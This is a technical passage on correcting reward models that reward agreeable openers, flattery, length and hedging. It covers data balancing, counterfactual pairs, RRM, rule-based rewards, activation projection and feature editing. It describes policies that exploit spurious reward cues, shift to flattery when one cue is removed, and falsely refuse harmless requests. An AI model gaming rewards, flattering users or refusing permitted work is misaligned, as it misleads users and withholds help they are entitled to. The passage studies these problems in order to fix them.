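The researchers would then record how often each policy uses each opener on harmless and unsafe prompts, and how often it refuses after each one. If the bonus works through the opener, the frequency of each opener should change while the refusal rate after each one stays roughly constant. If the refusal rate after each opener also changes, training has altered the decision to refuse in some other way. With one answer to each of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, a false refusal rate of 5.5% has a margin of error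 of about 2.8 percentage points. Detecting a small effect would therefore take several answers per prompt, a larger set of prompts and more than one training run for each bonus.

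## Removing the cue through training data and reward design

The easiest way to remove an opener bonus is to edit the preference data and retrain the reward model. If that fails, a team can change how the reward model learns from the data, or build part of the reward from written criteria. The team should measure the bonus first, because it may be negative. Skywork-V2-8B, for example, already scores answers lower when they open affirmatively, so penalising "Sure" would increase its error.

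### Stripping and balancing openers

A short program can delete "Sure," "Certainly!" and similar phrases from the start of every answer, chosen or rejected. A reward model trained on the edited data can't learn from the labels to reward these phrases, but it also can't learn to ignore them. The policy will still write "Sure," and the reward model may then score the word using a tendency inherited from its starting language model.

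Running the same program on the policy's answers before scoring them solves this. The reward model then receives identical text with or without the opener, so the bonus is zero for every phrase on the program's list. A phrase missing from the list, such as "Happy to help with that", could still raise the score. Apologies are harder to strip than agreeable openers because some, such as "I'm sorry for your loss", are part of the answer's content.

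Balancing keeps the openers but makes them equally common in chosen and rejected answers. The team has to do this separately for pairs that differ in compliance and pairs that don't. In the invented data used earlier, people chose the answer with "Sure" 240 times and rejected it 90 times. Discarding 150 of the 175 pairs in which a complying "Sure" answer beat a refusal would even out the totals, but it would also leave compliance with 25 wins and 25 losses, so the reward model would learn to give no reward for compliance.

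A better fix is to delete "Sure" from the complying answer in all 200 pairs where one answer complies and the other refuses. The complying answer is still preferred in 175 of those pairs and the refusal in 25, which supports the same bonus of about 1.95 points for compliance. The word now varies only in the 130 pairs where both answers comply, and the answer containing it is preferred in exactly half of them.

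*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI corrected a similar imbalance, though in refusals rather than opening words. After training on human safety comparisons, a policy refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. These comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's data, which shows how much damage a small part of the data can do. Only a third of the requests that deserved an answer had a refusal as a bad example, so refusals appeared as good answers three times as often as bad ones. For each request that deserved an answer, the team replaced one of the weaker answers with a refusal from a handwritten list of about 50, and the next policy no longer refused everything.

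### Pairs that isolate the opener

If existing data contains too few useful comparisons to balance, a team can write counterfactual pairs, which are new comparisons designed to break the link between the opener and the better answer.

| Request | Answer A | Answer B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long should I boil an egg? | "Sure. Boil it for eight minutes." | "Boil it for eight minutes." | Tie |
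| How many days are in a leap year? | "Certainly. A leap year has 365 days." | "A leap year has 366 days." | B is better |
| How do I kill a Python process? | "Of course. I can't help with killing." | "Find its process ID, then run the kill command on it." | B is better |

The egg pair trains the reward model to give no extra credit for "Sure" when an answer already complies. The leap-year pair trains it not to let an agreeable opener offset an error. The pair for the borderline Python request, which is harmless but sounds alarming, trains it to judge compliance by the body of the answer. The team also needs ties between refusals with and without "I'm sorry", or the reward model could still favor apologies.

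In both the leap-year and Python pairs, the opener appears only in the worse answer. A dataset full of such pairs would teach the reward model to penalise agreeable openers. Adding copies of the pairs with the opener moved to the better answer prevents this.

Ties need their own training penalty, because the usual one assumes a winner. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, use

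loss = −½ [ln σ(d) + ln σ(−d)],

where d is the difference between the two scores. The loss is smallest, at 0.693, when the scores are equal. It rises to 1.127 when they differ by 2 points, but only to 0.704 when they differ by 0.30. Ties therefore push hard against a large bonus and weakly against a small one, although the team can give them more weight in training. They also push against a penalty for the opener, which makes them a safer choice than one-sided pairs.

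A program should insert the opener, as with minimal pairs, rather than a language model. Srivastava and colleagues warn that a language model's paraphrase may change the content, and labeling the pair a tie would then teach the reward model to ignore a difference that matters.

### Retraining against flattery, length and jargon

Bharadwaj and colleagues further trained four reward models on counterfactual pairs for the five features they had studied. They took pairs from the Skywork preference data in which neither answer had the feature, then used GPT-4o to rewrite the rejected answer to add it, leaving the chosen answer unchanged. They made 500 pairs for sycophancy and between 500 and 1,000 for each of the other features.

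On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%. The gap between how often the reward models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy on RewardBench barely changed. Results differed widely between features, as shown here in percentage points.

| Feature | Change in how often the models preferred it | Change in miscalibration | 95% interval for miscalibration |
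|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists and structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Vagueness and jargon account for most of the improvement. For sycophancy, miscalibration rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The interval is wide enough that this increase could be chance, but Bharadwaj and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. The reward models already chose the sycophantic answer slightly less often than people did, and training widened that gap. The new pairs put flattery only in rejected answers, so they contained no examples that would limit the shift.

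Pairs with "Sure" only in the rejected answer could cause the same overcorrection, although the sycophantic rewrites could change more than the opening words.

Correcting several features together may slightly reduce accuracy. When Bharadwaj and colleagues pooled 1,500 pairs for length, jargon and vagueness, all three improved, and RewardBench accuracy fell by about 0.9% on average.

### RRM: borrowing answers from other prompts

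Counterfactual pairs require a team to know which phrases to target, but a method from Google DeepMind doesn't require this knowledge. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) try to remove any feature that helps an answer win regardless of the prompt. One of their examples is the phrase "Sure, here is the response:".

For each prompt, the method combines the prompt's two answers with the four answers to two other prompts chosen at random. These six answers form 15 pairs, one of which is the original comparison. Eight pairs match an answer to this prompt with an answer to another, and the answer to this prompt wins even if people originally rejected it. The remaining six pairs contain only answers to other prompts and count as ties.

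Suppose the phrase opens 10% of chosen answers and no rejected ones. In the original data, when only one answer in a pair has the phrase, that answer always wins. After adding the eight mismatched pairs, it wins only about 56% of the time, because the same answer loses when it appears under the wrong prompt. The ties further weaken the link between the phrase and winning. A reward model that easily recognises irrelevant answers could still favour the phrase in relevant ones, since answers with the phrase still always win in the original comparisons.

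Liu and colleagues added the phrase to each chosen answer with a probability of 10%, then trained one reward model on the resulting data and another on the expanded version. They sampled 8 or 64 answers to each test prompt, put the phrase in front of 5% to 50% of them, and had each reward model pick the best. The model trained on the expanded data was less likely to be swayed by the phrase. This is the closest published test of removing a bonus for an agreeable opener, although they planted the bonus themselves and made the phrase a far more reliable cue than it would be in ordinary data.

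The method produces 14 new pairs for every original one, but most are too easy to be useful. Liu and colleagues therefore scored a random half of the new pairs with the ordinary reward model and kept only those where its predicted probability was wrong by at least 0.2. Even so, the training set grew from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 80.6% to 84.2%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

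Later researchers have found RRM useful but possible to outperform. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) reports that comparing answers with random answers to other prompts is effective. Srivastava and colleagues compared their own method, Crome, with RRM. In Crome, a language model improves or worsens one real quality of an answer, such as its accuracy, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version. Crome also places pairs of answers under an unrelated prompt and labels them as ties.

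Srivastava and colleagues compared the methods on three starting models and two types of reward model. In all six combinations, average accuracy was higher with RRM than with ordinary training, and higher still with Crome. With Gemma-2-9B and a reward model that compares answers directly, the averages were 81.2% for ordinary training, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for Crome. In this setup, RRM lowered accuracy on safety questions from 77.5% to 74.7%, whereas Liu and colleagues had seen it rise. A team using RRM to remove an opener should check refusals separately.

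### Training the reward model to ignore the opener

A team can also leave the data alone and change the training objective. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, add a penalty for each unwanted feature, such as length or an agreeable tone:

penalty = sum over features j of [correlation between reward and feature j]².

The method calculates the correlations over each batch of training examples. A second term requires a wider gap between the scores when the two answers have similar unwanted features, so the reward model has to score them on some other difference. One training run can target several features.

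The correlation penalty has a serious flaw when applied to opening words, because it can penalize a reward model that ignores them. The invented reward model described earlier scores only compliance, but its scores have a correlation of about 0.52 with "Sure", so the penalty would push it to value compliance less. Calculating the correlation separately for complying answers and refusals would avoid this.

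Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) go further in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* by trying to remove the unwanted information from the reward model's input. They assume that hidden variables generate each prompt and answer, and that some of these are spurious while the others reflect what people value. An encoder compresses the text into two sets of numbers, from which a decoder must reconstruct it. A penalty keeps one set independent of a label for the unwanted feature, such as whether the answer has a particular opener. The reward model then learns from that set alone.

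Ng and colleagues prove that this method can recover the non-spurious variables, up to a reversible transformation, under two main assumptions. These variables must be independent of the label, and changing the label must noticeably change the distribution of the spurious variables. Ordinary preference data would violate the first assumption, because answers that begin with "Sure" are more likely to comply. The method would then discard compliance as spurious, along with the word. To prevent this, a team would first have to balance the openers across complying answers and refusals.

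A second proof requires several people to judge the answers, but it doesn't need a label for the opener. Each person must care about every valued quality, and no spurious feature may influence everyone's judgments. If everyone slightly preferred "Certainly", the method could not distinguish the word from a real quality.

The experiments used a label, and one involved an opener. Its prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a right or wrong answer. In the training data, the researchers often put "Yes, you are right." before the preferred answer when the user was right, and less often before the rejected answer when the user was wrong. They then varied how well the phrase predicted the better answer in the test data. The new method's worst accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for an earlier method that penalises dependence on the feature.

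This is encouraging evidence that a reward model can learn to disregard a fixed opener. But the phrase expresses agreement about a fact rather than willingness to help, and 63% is only modestly better than the roughly 50% expected from guessing. The reward models were also small, built on BERT, and far less capable than current ones.

### Rewards built from stated criteria

Mu and colleagues' rule-based rewards were an early attempt to specify the wanted behaviour directly. They broke OpenAI's safety instructions into yes-or-no statements, such as "contains a short apology", "refuses", "is judgmental" and "complies". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer, and the policy receives

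total reward = reward model's score + sum of [weight × probability].

To fit the weights, the researchers generated four answers to each prompt, ranging from ideal to unacceptable. For each pair of answers with a known ranking, the loss was max(0, 1 + R(worse) − R(better)), where R is the total reward. The loss is zero when the better answer's reward is at least one point higher.

The rules treated apologies and tone as part of a good refusal. For most forbidden requests, the ideal answer briefly apologised and said the model couldn't help, without criticising the user. When a user wanted to self-harm, the ideal apology acknowledged their feelings. For requests the model should answer, refusals scored lower.

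Human reviewers checked three versions of a large policy. The F1 score combines the other two columns.

| Training | Avoided unsafe content | Answered harmless requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety comparisons | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

The rules prevented most of the false refusals that came with the human comparisons, and the researchers needed only 518 labelled answers to tune the grader's instructions. But the grader had to be a capable model, because average accuracy on the statements ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest.

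Written rules don't automatically remove an opener bonus, because the total reward still includes the reward model's score. If "Sure," adds 0.30 points on average, a statement about agreeable openers would need a weight of −0.30 to cancel it. In their grader's instructions, Mu and colleagues also illustrate a helpful answer with one that begins "Certainly!", and a grader might treat the word itself as a sign of helpfulness.

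A more recent method replaces the reward model's score entirely. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) started with Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its models should behave. They turned it into 329 separately scored criteria and used 89 of them in their experiments. Three language models each ranked sets of answers using the constitution as a guide. The researchers then found the criterion weights that best reproduced each model's rankings.

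The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy was positive for Gemma 3 12B, near zero for Qwen3 14B, and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. The wrong sign on Gemma's weight made the preference visible, whereas an ordinary reward model could have learned the same preference without anyone noticing.

The grader scored sycophancy by checking whether an answer differed in substance from new answers to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. The researchers then increased the penalty on sycophancy, used the adjusted reward to pick the best of several existing answers to each prompt, and trained the policies to imitate the chosen answers. They tested the policies by asking them to rate the same text after the user said they liked it and after the user said they disliked it. A larger penalty substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings in all three models, even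 for types of text absent from the training data.

Gaebler and colleagues also refitted the weights so that undesirable behaviours couldn't have positive weights and desirable ones couldn't have negative weights. The results were qualitatively similar. This sign constraint can stop the reward from favouring flattery, but it doesn't guarantee a penalty, because the weight can still be zero.

This approach separates compliance and agreement from the opening word. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the policies more helpful but also more harmful, while the weight on sycophancy controlled how they responded to the user's opinion. If the rubric has no criterion for openers, "Sure" can't earn reward directly, but it could still earn it indirectly if the grader scored answers that begin with it as more helpful. The team should therefore strip openers before grading or run minimal pairs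 through the full rubric. Gaebler and colleagues caution that behaviours missing from the rubric remain uncontrolled, and they didn't test training in which the policy keeps generating new answers.

### Competing rewards for false refusals

A team mainly worried about false refusals can target them directly. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* trains a model that reasons before it answers. On harmful prompts, training rewards the reasoning for exploring harmful ideas, up to a cap of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and rewards the final answer for being safe. These rewards compete because harmful reasoning tends to lead to a harmful answer. On harmless prompts, the model gets a single reward for helpfulness.

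The idea is that a model learns to tell dangerous requests from ones that only look dangerous by considering the harmful interpretation before deciding. The researchers first applied the sum of the two rewards to the whole response. The reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Applying each reward only to its own part of the response fixed this.

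The resulting model has 1.5 billion parameters and averages the weights of four training runs. It scored 0.930 on a combined measure of resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. A model trained on answer safety alone scored 0.892, and one trained with the combined reward applied to the whole response scored 0.910. The harmless requests came from XSTest and two other collections of prompts that sound risky. The combined score doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer false refusals.

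This method doesn't remove extra reward for particular opening words. In the paper's example, the model finishes its reasoning and then refuses with "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." The method may weaken the link between a risky-looking prompt and an automatic apology, but testing that would require counting opening phrases before and after training.

### Choosing where to start

| Option | Main cost | Access required | Typical failure |
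|---|---|---|---|
| Strip or balance openers | A short program and a new training run | Preference data and reward model training | Missed phrases, or a distorted reward for compliance |
| Counterfactual pairs and ties | Hundreds or thousands of new pairs | Reward model training | A bonus turns into a penalty |
| RRM | More than three times the training data | Preference data and reward model training | Lower accuracy on reasoning or safety |
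| Correlation penalty or hidden variables | Labels for the opener, and sometimes an extra encoder | The reward model's training objective | Compliance disappears along with the opener |
| Rule-based rewards | Written rules, some human labels and a grader | The policy's reward function | Grader errors, or a bonus left in the original score |
| Rubric with constrained weights | Grading every answer on dozens of criteria | The policy's reward function | Behaviours missing from the rubric |
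| Competing rewards | A reasoning model and careful tuning | Policy training, including the reasoning | Harmful reasoning spreads to harmless prompts |

A team that trains its own reward model should start with balanced data and programmatic ties, which take little effort and can correct either a bonus or a penalty. A team that can only get scores from someone else's reward model can strip openers before scoring or add its own criteria to the reward. A team that has the reward model's weights but not its training data could edit the finished model instead. Every team should measure length, confidence and agreement again afterwards, because removing one bias can strengthen another.

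## Correcting a trained reward model and checking the result

A team that has a reward model's weights but can't retrain it can still edit how it scores answers. The edit may need only a few hundred pairs of answers. It is harder to show that the edit removed the bonus for compliant-sounding openers without damaging anything else.

### Projecting a phrase out of the score

At its last layer, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, the final activation. A component called the reward head, usually a weighted sum, turns that list into the score. Fein and colleagues remove the part of the activation that signals an unwanted phrase:

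1. Write pairs of answers that differ only in the phrase, and record the activation h at the last token of each answer.
2. Average the activations with the phrase, average those without it, and subtract the second average from the first.
3. Divide this difference by its length, which gives a direction p of length 1.
4. Before scoring any new answer, replace h with h − α(p·h)p.

The product p·h measures how far the activation extends along p, and α sets how much of that to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. To remove the directions for several phrases at once, the researchers first make those directions perpendicular to each other.

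Suppose the activation has only two numbers, one for how well the answer does the task and one for how friendly it is. The score is the task number plus 0.6 times the friendliness number. A good answer has the activation (2, 0) and scores 2.0. Adding "Sure," changes the activation to (2, 0.5) and raises the score to 2.3, a bonus of 0.30. The difference between the activations is (0, 0.5), so p is (0, 1). The projection sets friendliness to zero, so both versions score 2.0. A worse answer at (1, 0) still scores 1.0, so the projection has removed no information about quality.

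The result changes if quality lies partly along p. Suppose the reward head uses only the task number, but "Sure," raises that number too, because training answers that began with it usually complied. Adding the word now moves the activation by (0.3, 0.4). The bonus is again 0.30, but p is (0.6, 0.8). After the projection, the score equals 0.64 times the task number minus 0.48 times the friendliness number.

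| Answer | Activation | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | (2, 0) | 2.00 | 1.28 |
| Good, with "Sure," | (2.3, 0.4) | 2.30 | 1.28 |
| Mediocre | (1.5, 0) | 1.50 | 0.96 |
| Good and friendly throughout | (2, 1) | 2.00 | 0.80 |

The bonus has disappeared, but so has part of the reward for quality. The gap between the good and mediocre answers has shrunk from 0.50 to 0.32. The friendly answer now scores below the mediocre one because the projection has created a penalty for friendliness that the reward model did not have.

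With a weighted-sum reward head and α = 1, the average bonus over the pairs used to calculate p always falls to exactly zero. This follows from the algebra, so it is not evidence that the correction works on other prompts. Those pairs should include both complying answers and refusals, each with and without the opener. If a team instead compared natural answers that begin with "Sure" to natural answers that begin with "I'm sorry", p would mostly represent compliance, and the projection would remove the reward for doing what the user asked.

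### Hedging yields, agreement resists

The method worked well on hedging. Before the projection, hedging the correct answer lowered the five reward models' accuracy by 9.4 to 30.6 points. Afterwards, the effect ranged from a 1.8-point drop to a 3.6-point gain.

The corrected models still scored hedged and direct answers differently. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always preferred the direct version of a correct answer. After the projection, it preferred the direct version 65.4% of the time on questions where it could identify the correct answer, and 33.7% of the time where it couldn't. The general penalty for hedging had apparently hidden some useful information about the model's certainty.

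The effect also carried over to other kinds of prompt. On RewardBench 2, the projection changed which answer a model preferred in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.29 for uncertainty on a ten-point scale, compared with 2.40 for the others.

Fein and colleagues report a mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 of 70.1% both before and after the correction, but their figures for the five models average 70.2% before and 69.8% after. The old OpenAssistant model lost the most, at 2.2 points. Their statistical test ruled out a loss of 5 points, but that margin is generous, since about 5 points separate the top five models on the leaderboard.

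Accuracy also doesn't reveal changes in the scale of the scores. In one Skywork model, the average gap between preferred and rejected answers fell from 20.2 points to 5.2. Training with the same β would have the same effect as making β about four times as large with the original scores. An opener might become less common only because the whole reward was weaker.

A projection can also be too strong. In another experiment, the researchers labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether the answer was correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, but fell to about 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it stayed at 0.35 at α = 0.5 and fell to 0.13 at α = 1. The full projection had removed useful information along with the bias, as in the example where quality lay partly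 along p.

The method worked poorly on agreement with the user. Here p was the difference between accepting and rejecting the user's suggested answer. On maths questions, the projection raised the rate at which the Allen Institute's model favoured the user's wrong answer from 75.6% to 88.7%. On MMLU that rate fell from 50.0% to 36.2%, but the model also accepted fewer good suggestions. When it had been wrong on its own and the user suggested the right answer, it accepted that answer 82.6% of the time before the projection and 37.2% after. Fein and colleagues conclude that agreement shares a direction with information the reward model needs.

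### Would "Sure" behave like a hedge?

Nobody appears to have published a test of this projection on agreeable openers, so what follows is inference. On ordinary requests, "Sure," would probably behave like a hedge, because it is a short, fixed phrase that a program can add or remove without changing the rest of the answer. The method would also work on a penalty, such as the one in Skywork-V2-8B, because it removes any effect along p, positive or negative.

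The correction is less likely to work on improper requests and on questions with a false premise. Answering "am I right?" with "Absolutely" expresses agreement, the bias that resisted correction. The effect of an opener may also change sign with the prompt. If "Sure," moves the activation one way for recipes and another way for weapons, a single p can cancel the average effect but leave the separate effects in place. A team could check this by calculating p for each of the four prompt groups. If the directions are nearly the same, one projection may work for all four groups. If they differ, the opener is probably entangled with compliance or agreement.

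### Editing features, neurons or the reward head

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edit a different part of the reward model in *SteerRM*. They use a sparse autoencoder, which represents a layer's activity as a large set of features, only a few of them active at once. They wrote 500 pairs of answers with identical wording, one with Markdown formatting and one in plain text, and looked for features that responded strongly and consistently to the formatting. Most were in the first few layers. When the model scores an answer, the method sets the top ten features to zero and rebuilds the activity without them.

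The researchers tested six reward models on RM-Bench. Accuracy rose by an average of 7.3 points on the "hard" comparisons, which pair a plain correct answer with a better-formatted wrong one. It fell by 5.1 points on the "easy" comparisons, where formatting favours the correct answer, as one would expect after removing a shortcut. It fell by only 1 point when both answers had the same formatting.

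They also ran the closest published test of correcting for the effect of an agreeable opener. They took 200 maths and coding comparisons and had a language model add polite phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. An older Skywork model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%, then rose to 66.0% after they suppressed features linked to politeness. This suggests that the effect of a stock phrase can be corrected, but the drop was only nine comparisons, and the phrases didn't have to come first in the answer.

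Sun and colleagues report that a simpler correction, subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain answers at each layer, reduced accuracy almost to chance. This correction subtracts the same amount from every answer, whether or not it contains any formatting, and the disturbance then passes through later layers. The projection also starts from an average difference, but it acts only on the final activation and removes only each answer's component along p.

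In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with a cue and fix each neuron's activity at its median, so the cue can no longer change it. The five cues are length, paragraph breaks, words copied from the prompt, bold text and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!". The edit changes 1.7% of the neurons in a small reward model called GRM and 0.085% of those in FsfairX.

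The benchmark gains were small. GRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons rose from 45.7% to 47.6%, while FsfairX's fell from 49.8% to 49.0%. The benefit was clearer in policies trained with DPO on preferences from the corrected models. With GRM, a Llama 3 policy's length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 41.9%. Choosing neurons by their correlation with an opener such as "Sure" is risky, because neurons that respond to compliance will also correlate with it. Minimal pairs would be a safer way to choose them.

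*BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes only the weights of the reward head. The method trains an encoder to represent attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy, using both natural differences between answers and controlled rewrites. It then calculates a direction in which to adjust the reward head for each attribute, and limits the size of the adjustment to avoid losing too much accuracy. Given a new set of answers, it applies the corrections for the attributes that most affect their scores. This step doesn't require data on which answers people preferred.

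With a weighted-sum reward head, adjusting the head along a direction has the same effect on scores as projecting that direction out of the activation. The method therefore differs from Fein and colleagues' in how it chooses the direction and the strength. When the researchers used the encoder's own direction for each attribute, a single correction improved accuracy on three bias benchmarks by about half a point. When they instead used the direction along which the activations varied with the attribute, it improved accuracy by 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 points.

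They also trained policies with the edited reward model. Responses from one based on Qwen3-4B averaged 285 words, compared with 331 after training with the original reward model and 274 before training. Claude Sonnet 5 gave this policy half the sycophancy score of the one trained with the original reward model, and answer quality didn't fall. The lower score doesn't show whether the policy still agreed with users who were right, the case in which the projection failed.

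| Method | What it edits | Main requirement | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Fein and colleagues) | The final activation | Minimal pairs | Hedging penalty close to zero |
| SteerRM (Sun and colleagues) | Ten features in early layers | A ready-made sparse autoencoder | +7.3 points on hard comparisons, −5.1 on easy ones |
| Neuron editing (Shinoda and colleagues) | Under 2% of neurons | 500 benchmark examples for choosing neurons | Small benchmark changes, better trained policies |
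| BiasReducer (Liu, Miao and colleagues) | The reward head's weights | Preference data, rewrites and an encoder | +8.3, +18.0 and +6.9 points on three benchmarks |

For a single known opener, projection is the sensible place to start because it needs the least preparation and its effect is easy to calculate. BiasReducer is better suited to a team that wants to correct several attributes across many datasets. It doesn't include agreeable openers among its attributes, so the team would have to add them.

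### Why another cue can take over

Removing the reward for one cue can make another more common, even if the other cue's reward stays the same. Suppose a policy begins 20% of its answers with "Sure," and 10% with "Great question!", and both openers earn a bonus of 0.30. The table uses the formula for the ideal policy at β = 0.1.

| Opener | Before training | Both earn the bonus | Only "Great question!" earns it |
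|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure," | 20% | 60% | 7% |
| "Great question!" | 10% | 30% | 69% |
| None | 70% | 10% | 24% |

Removing the bonus for "Sure," more than doubles the share of answers that begin with "Great question!", so users would get flattery instead of a harmless filler word. An answer can begin with only one of these openers, and answers that would have started with "Sure," now start with the one that still earns a reward.

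*Reward Bias Substitution* describes this as a general problem with correcting one bias at a time. In its main experiment, on length, the researchers trained a small Llama policy using Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and subtracted up to 8 points per 100 tokens of an answer. They ran each of three penalty levels, including zero, with four random seeds.

At the highest length penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the policy's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty must have caused both changes. The paper's explanation is that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models already favour answers that don't hedge.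 That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that overconfidence caused the wrong answers. The heavy penalty might also have removed useful reasoning.

Shinoda and colleagues found a smaller example with exclamation marks, a cue closer to agreeable openers. When they applied two existing length corrections to GRM, the trained Gemma policy's average number of exclamation marks per answer rose from 0.50 to 0.66 with one and 0.62 with the other. Their own method left it at 0.49. Neither length correction caused a rise with FsfairX, so the side effect depends on the reward model.

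A benchmark can't detect this kind of substitution, because it scores a fixed set of answers and the problem arises in the answers the policy writes later. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that this holds even when the true quality of every benchmark answer is known. It constructs four cases that differ only in the starting policy, with the same reward model, correction and benchmark results. In one case the correction succeeds cleanly, in another it improves quality but shifts a different bias, in a third it shifts the bias without improving quality, and in the last it makes the answers worse.

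Averaging across prompts can also conceal a failure. The researchers retested an earlier length correction on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. Among answers to the same prompt, the four newer reward models now scored longer answers lower, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the old one. Over all answers, however, the average strength of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.32 to 0.04. The same-prompt result matters more because the policy learns from comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues' length correction did better in the retest, but it too lowered answer quality with one of the five reward models.

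### When a correction goes too far

Correcting a reward model's bias can reverse it. The developers of the newer reward models curated their training data to remove the usual preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested the result with maths problems, pairing a wrong solution first with a concise correct one and then with the same correct solution padded to nearly three times the length. The Allen Institute's model preferred the concise correct solution to the wrong one 81.2% of the time, but the padded one only 56.2% of the time. The old OpenAssistant model had the opposite bias, preferring the concise solution 49.5% of the time and the padded one 83.7%. A second correction, projecting out the length direction, reversed much of the Allen Institute model's bias against padded solutions, raising its rate for them to 75.5%.

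An opener correction could overshoot in the same way. Suppose a team measures an average bonus of 0.30 for "Sure," and subtracts 0.30 from the score of every answer that begins with it. If the bonus is really 0.60 on ordinary requests and zero on improper ones, the correction leaves a bonus of 0.30 on ordinary requests, where it matters most, and adds a penalty of 0.30 on improper ones, where there was no bias.

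*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends repeating a harmful correction at partial strength. If the policy's answers improve at α = 0.5 but get worse at α = 1, the correction was too strong. If they don't improve at any strength, the correction is removing something useful, and the team needs a different direction.

### An acceptance test

The following checks run from cheapest to most expensive, so a team can reject a bad correction before it trains a policy.

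1. **The opener bonus is close to zero in each prompt group.** The team should measure it with new minimal pairs in all four groups. The whole confidence interval should fall inside a limit chosen in advance, such as a tenth of the standard deviation among answers to the same prompt. The standard deviation should come from the corrected model, because a projection can shrink the whole scale.

2. **No substitute has gained a bonus.** The same test should cover "Great question!", "Happy to help.", "I'm sorry," and a neutral opener, before and after the correction. A substitute that already had a bonus also needs correcting, since it may spread once "Sure," stops competing with it. The team should repeat its measurements of length, confidence and agreement as well.

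3. **Benchmark accuracy holds.** The team should compare the original and corrected models on the same questions and report safety questions separately. An allowed loss of 1 point is more reasonable than 5 for such a narrow edit.

4. **The policy's behaviour improves.** The team should train one policy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one, from the same starting point. If the correction changed the scale of the scores, β should change in proportion. Best-of-n selection is a cheaper first check, though it can only choose among answers the policy already writes. *Reward Bias Substitution* advises using at least two starting policies from different model families.

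The last check is to count how often each opener appears, how often the policy complies with improper requests, and how often it refuses harmless ones. Graders should judge compliance and refusal with the opener removed. If "Sure," is as common as before, the bonus probably wasn't the main cause, and the correction has little value even if it does no harm. If false refusals rise, the team should check whether the reward model now favors apologies or rewards compliance less than before, and fix the correction before trying again.

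An increase in improper compliance should stop the release, even if the corrected model has passed every other check. A repetitive opener is mostly an annoyance, and removing it can't justify more harmful answers. The test must be large enough to detect the increase. If both policies comply with about 5% of improper requests, estimating the difference to within 2 percentage points takes more than 900 independent answers from each. XSTest's 200 unsafe prompts, with one answer each, would leave a margin of error of more than 4 points, so finding no significant increase on them would not be enough to approve the corrected model.
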